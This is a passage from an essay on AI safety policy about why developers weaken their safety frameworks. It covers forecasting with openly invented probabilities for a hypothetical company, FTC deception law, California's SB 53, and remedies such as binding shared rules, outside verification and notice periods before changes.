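Critics have a stronger case for considering motive when they want to predict what a company will do. Suppose that a developer that loosened a rule because of what it had learned has a 15% chance of dropping another expensive rule within a year, while one that gave way to pressure has a 60% chance. The evidence in the earlier example made it about 84% likely that pressure was the main reason for Larkfield's deletion. The chance that Larkfield will drop another expensive rule is then:

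(0.84 × 60%) + (0.16 × 15%) = about 53%

If learning and pressure were equally likely to be the motive, the forecast would be about 38%. These percentages are invented, but an outsider who is unsure of the motive can make a forecast in the same way.

Larkfield's record might give a similar forecast to a diagnosis of its motive, with less work. If Larkfield had dropped an expensive rule in three of the past six years, a simple estimate of the chance that it drops one next year would be 50%. A diagnosis becomes more useful when conditions change. If all of Larkfield's rivals adopted strict rules tomorrow, the estimate from its record would still be 50%, but someone who thought competition had caused the earlier changes would give a lower one.

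The cause of a weakened commitment matters more than the private motive behind it when an outsider is trying to predict what a developer will do. Directors who fear losing sales and directors who fear that a careless rival will take the lead would both tend to loosen the rules when rivals move ahead. The outsider can often predict their decisions equally well without knowing which fear they have, although the difference matters a great deal for blame.

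### How the law treats intent

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main American law against deceiving consumers. It set out its test for deception in 1983 and repeated it in an enforcement policy statement (FTC, 2016). A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they do or decide. The test does not require the company to have intended to deceive anyone. The 1983 statement lists failing to perform promised services as an example of a deceptive practice.

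Weakening a safety framework may still be legal. A court might have to decide whether the framework was commercial speech and whether customers chose a product because of it. A company that announces a change before acting on it is in a much better legal position than one that keeps advertising a rule it has dropped. But under the test, officials can protect people who rely on a company's statements without proving what its executives were thinking.

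Under some laws, a company's state of mind matters. California's SB 53, for example, makes an exception for statements made in good faith, but it requires a company to justify a material change whatever the motive.

### Remedies for each diagnosis

Motive and cause also matter to anyone who wants to prevent further weakening, because a remedy for one cause can do little about another.

| Diagnosis | Main remedy | What could go wrong if the diagnosis is mistaken |
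|---|---|---|
| The company learned that its rule was faulty | Better tests and clearer thresholds | A company under pressure may reinterpret or ignore the results |
| Competition made the rule too costly | Binding rules for every leading developer | Lawmakers may copy a faulty threshold into law |
| The company feared fines for breaking its own promises | Minimum requirements that it can't avoid by promising less | The law may add duties without improving safety |
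| Outsiders can't tell | Outside verification | Reviewers may confirm compliance with a rule that is too weak |

Remedies for different motives can conflict. Larger fines for breaking a published framework would make it harder for a company to give in to competitive pressure. But if legal risk is the problem, they would also encourage the company to publish weaker promises.

Shared rules are the natural answer to competition, but they should still allow for learning. Karnofsky favours a system modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, in which developers would have to make a case that their risks are low but could choose how to make it. Lawmakers would not have to guess the right threshold years ahead, though a regulator would need enough expertise to reject a bad argument. The European Union's code of practice partly resembles this system. Its signatories promise to proceed only if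 a model's systemic risks are acceptable, but they decide that themselves.

Karnofsky also reports that lawmakers are much more willing to require practices that companies already follow. If he is right, better voluntary practices help make binding rules possible, and abandoning a practice may make it harder to pass a law requiring it. This is a reason for a company to keep a workable rule even if the rule does little good while no other company follows it.

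Outside verification is useful whatever the motive for weakening a commitment, because it shows whether tests work and whether companies follow their rules, but it would be hard to set up well. Karnofsky writes that many of Anthropic's employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best able to review the company. Government agencies would have fewer such ties, but he thinks they are unlikely to want to comment publicly on one company's practices. A reviewer paid from a common fund and chosen by someone other than the developer would avoid some of these conflicts of interest.

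The complete lists of changes that Zhu proposes are less burdensome and also make sense whatever the reason for a change. A company that changed its policy because it learned something would lose little by publishing them, and one under pressure would find it harder to loosen a rule unnoticed. It would also help if developers marked each clause as a promise or an aim and described in advance what would justify changing it. Karnofsky has a private document on when he thinks Anthropic should pause alone, and says he may adapt it for publication. Even if it weren't binding, outsiders could compare it with what the company later did.

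Developers could also give notice before a weaker rule takes effect, which neither Anthropic's policy nor California's law requires. If Larkfield had to wait 60 days after announcing that it would delete its security promise, staff, customers and regulators could object while the promise still applied. The delay would do little harm if the mock attacks really had shown the rule to be useless. In the rare case where keeping a rule is dangerous, an outside reviewer could allow an immediate change.
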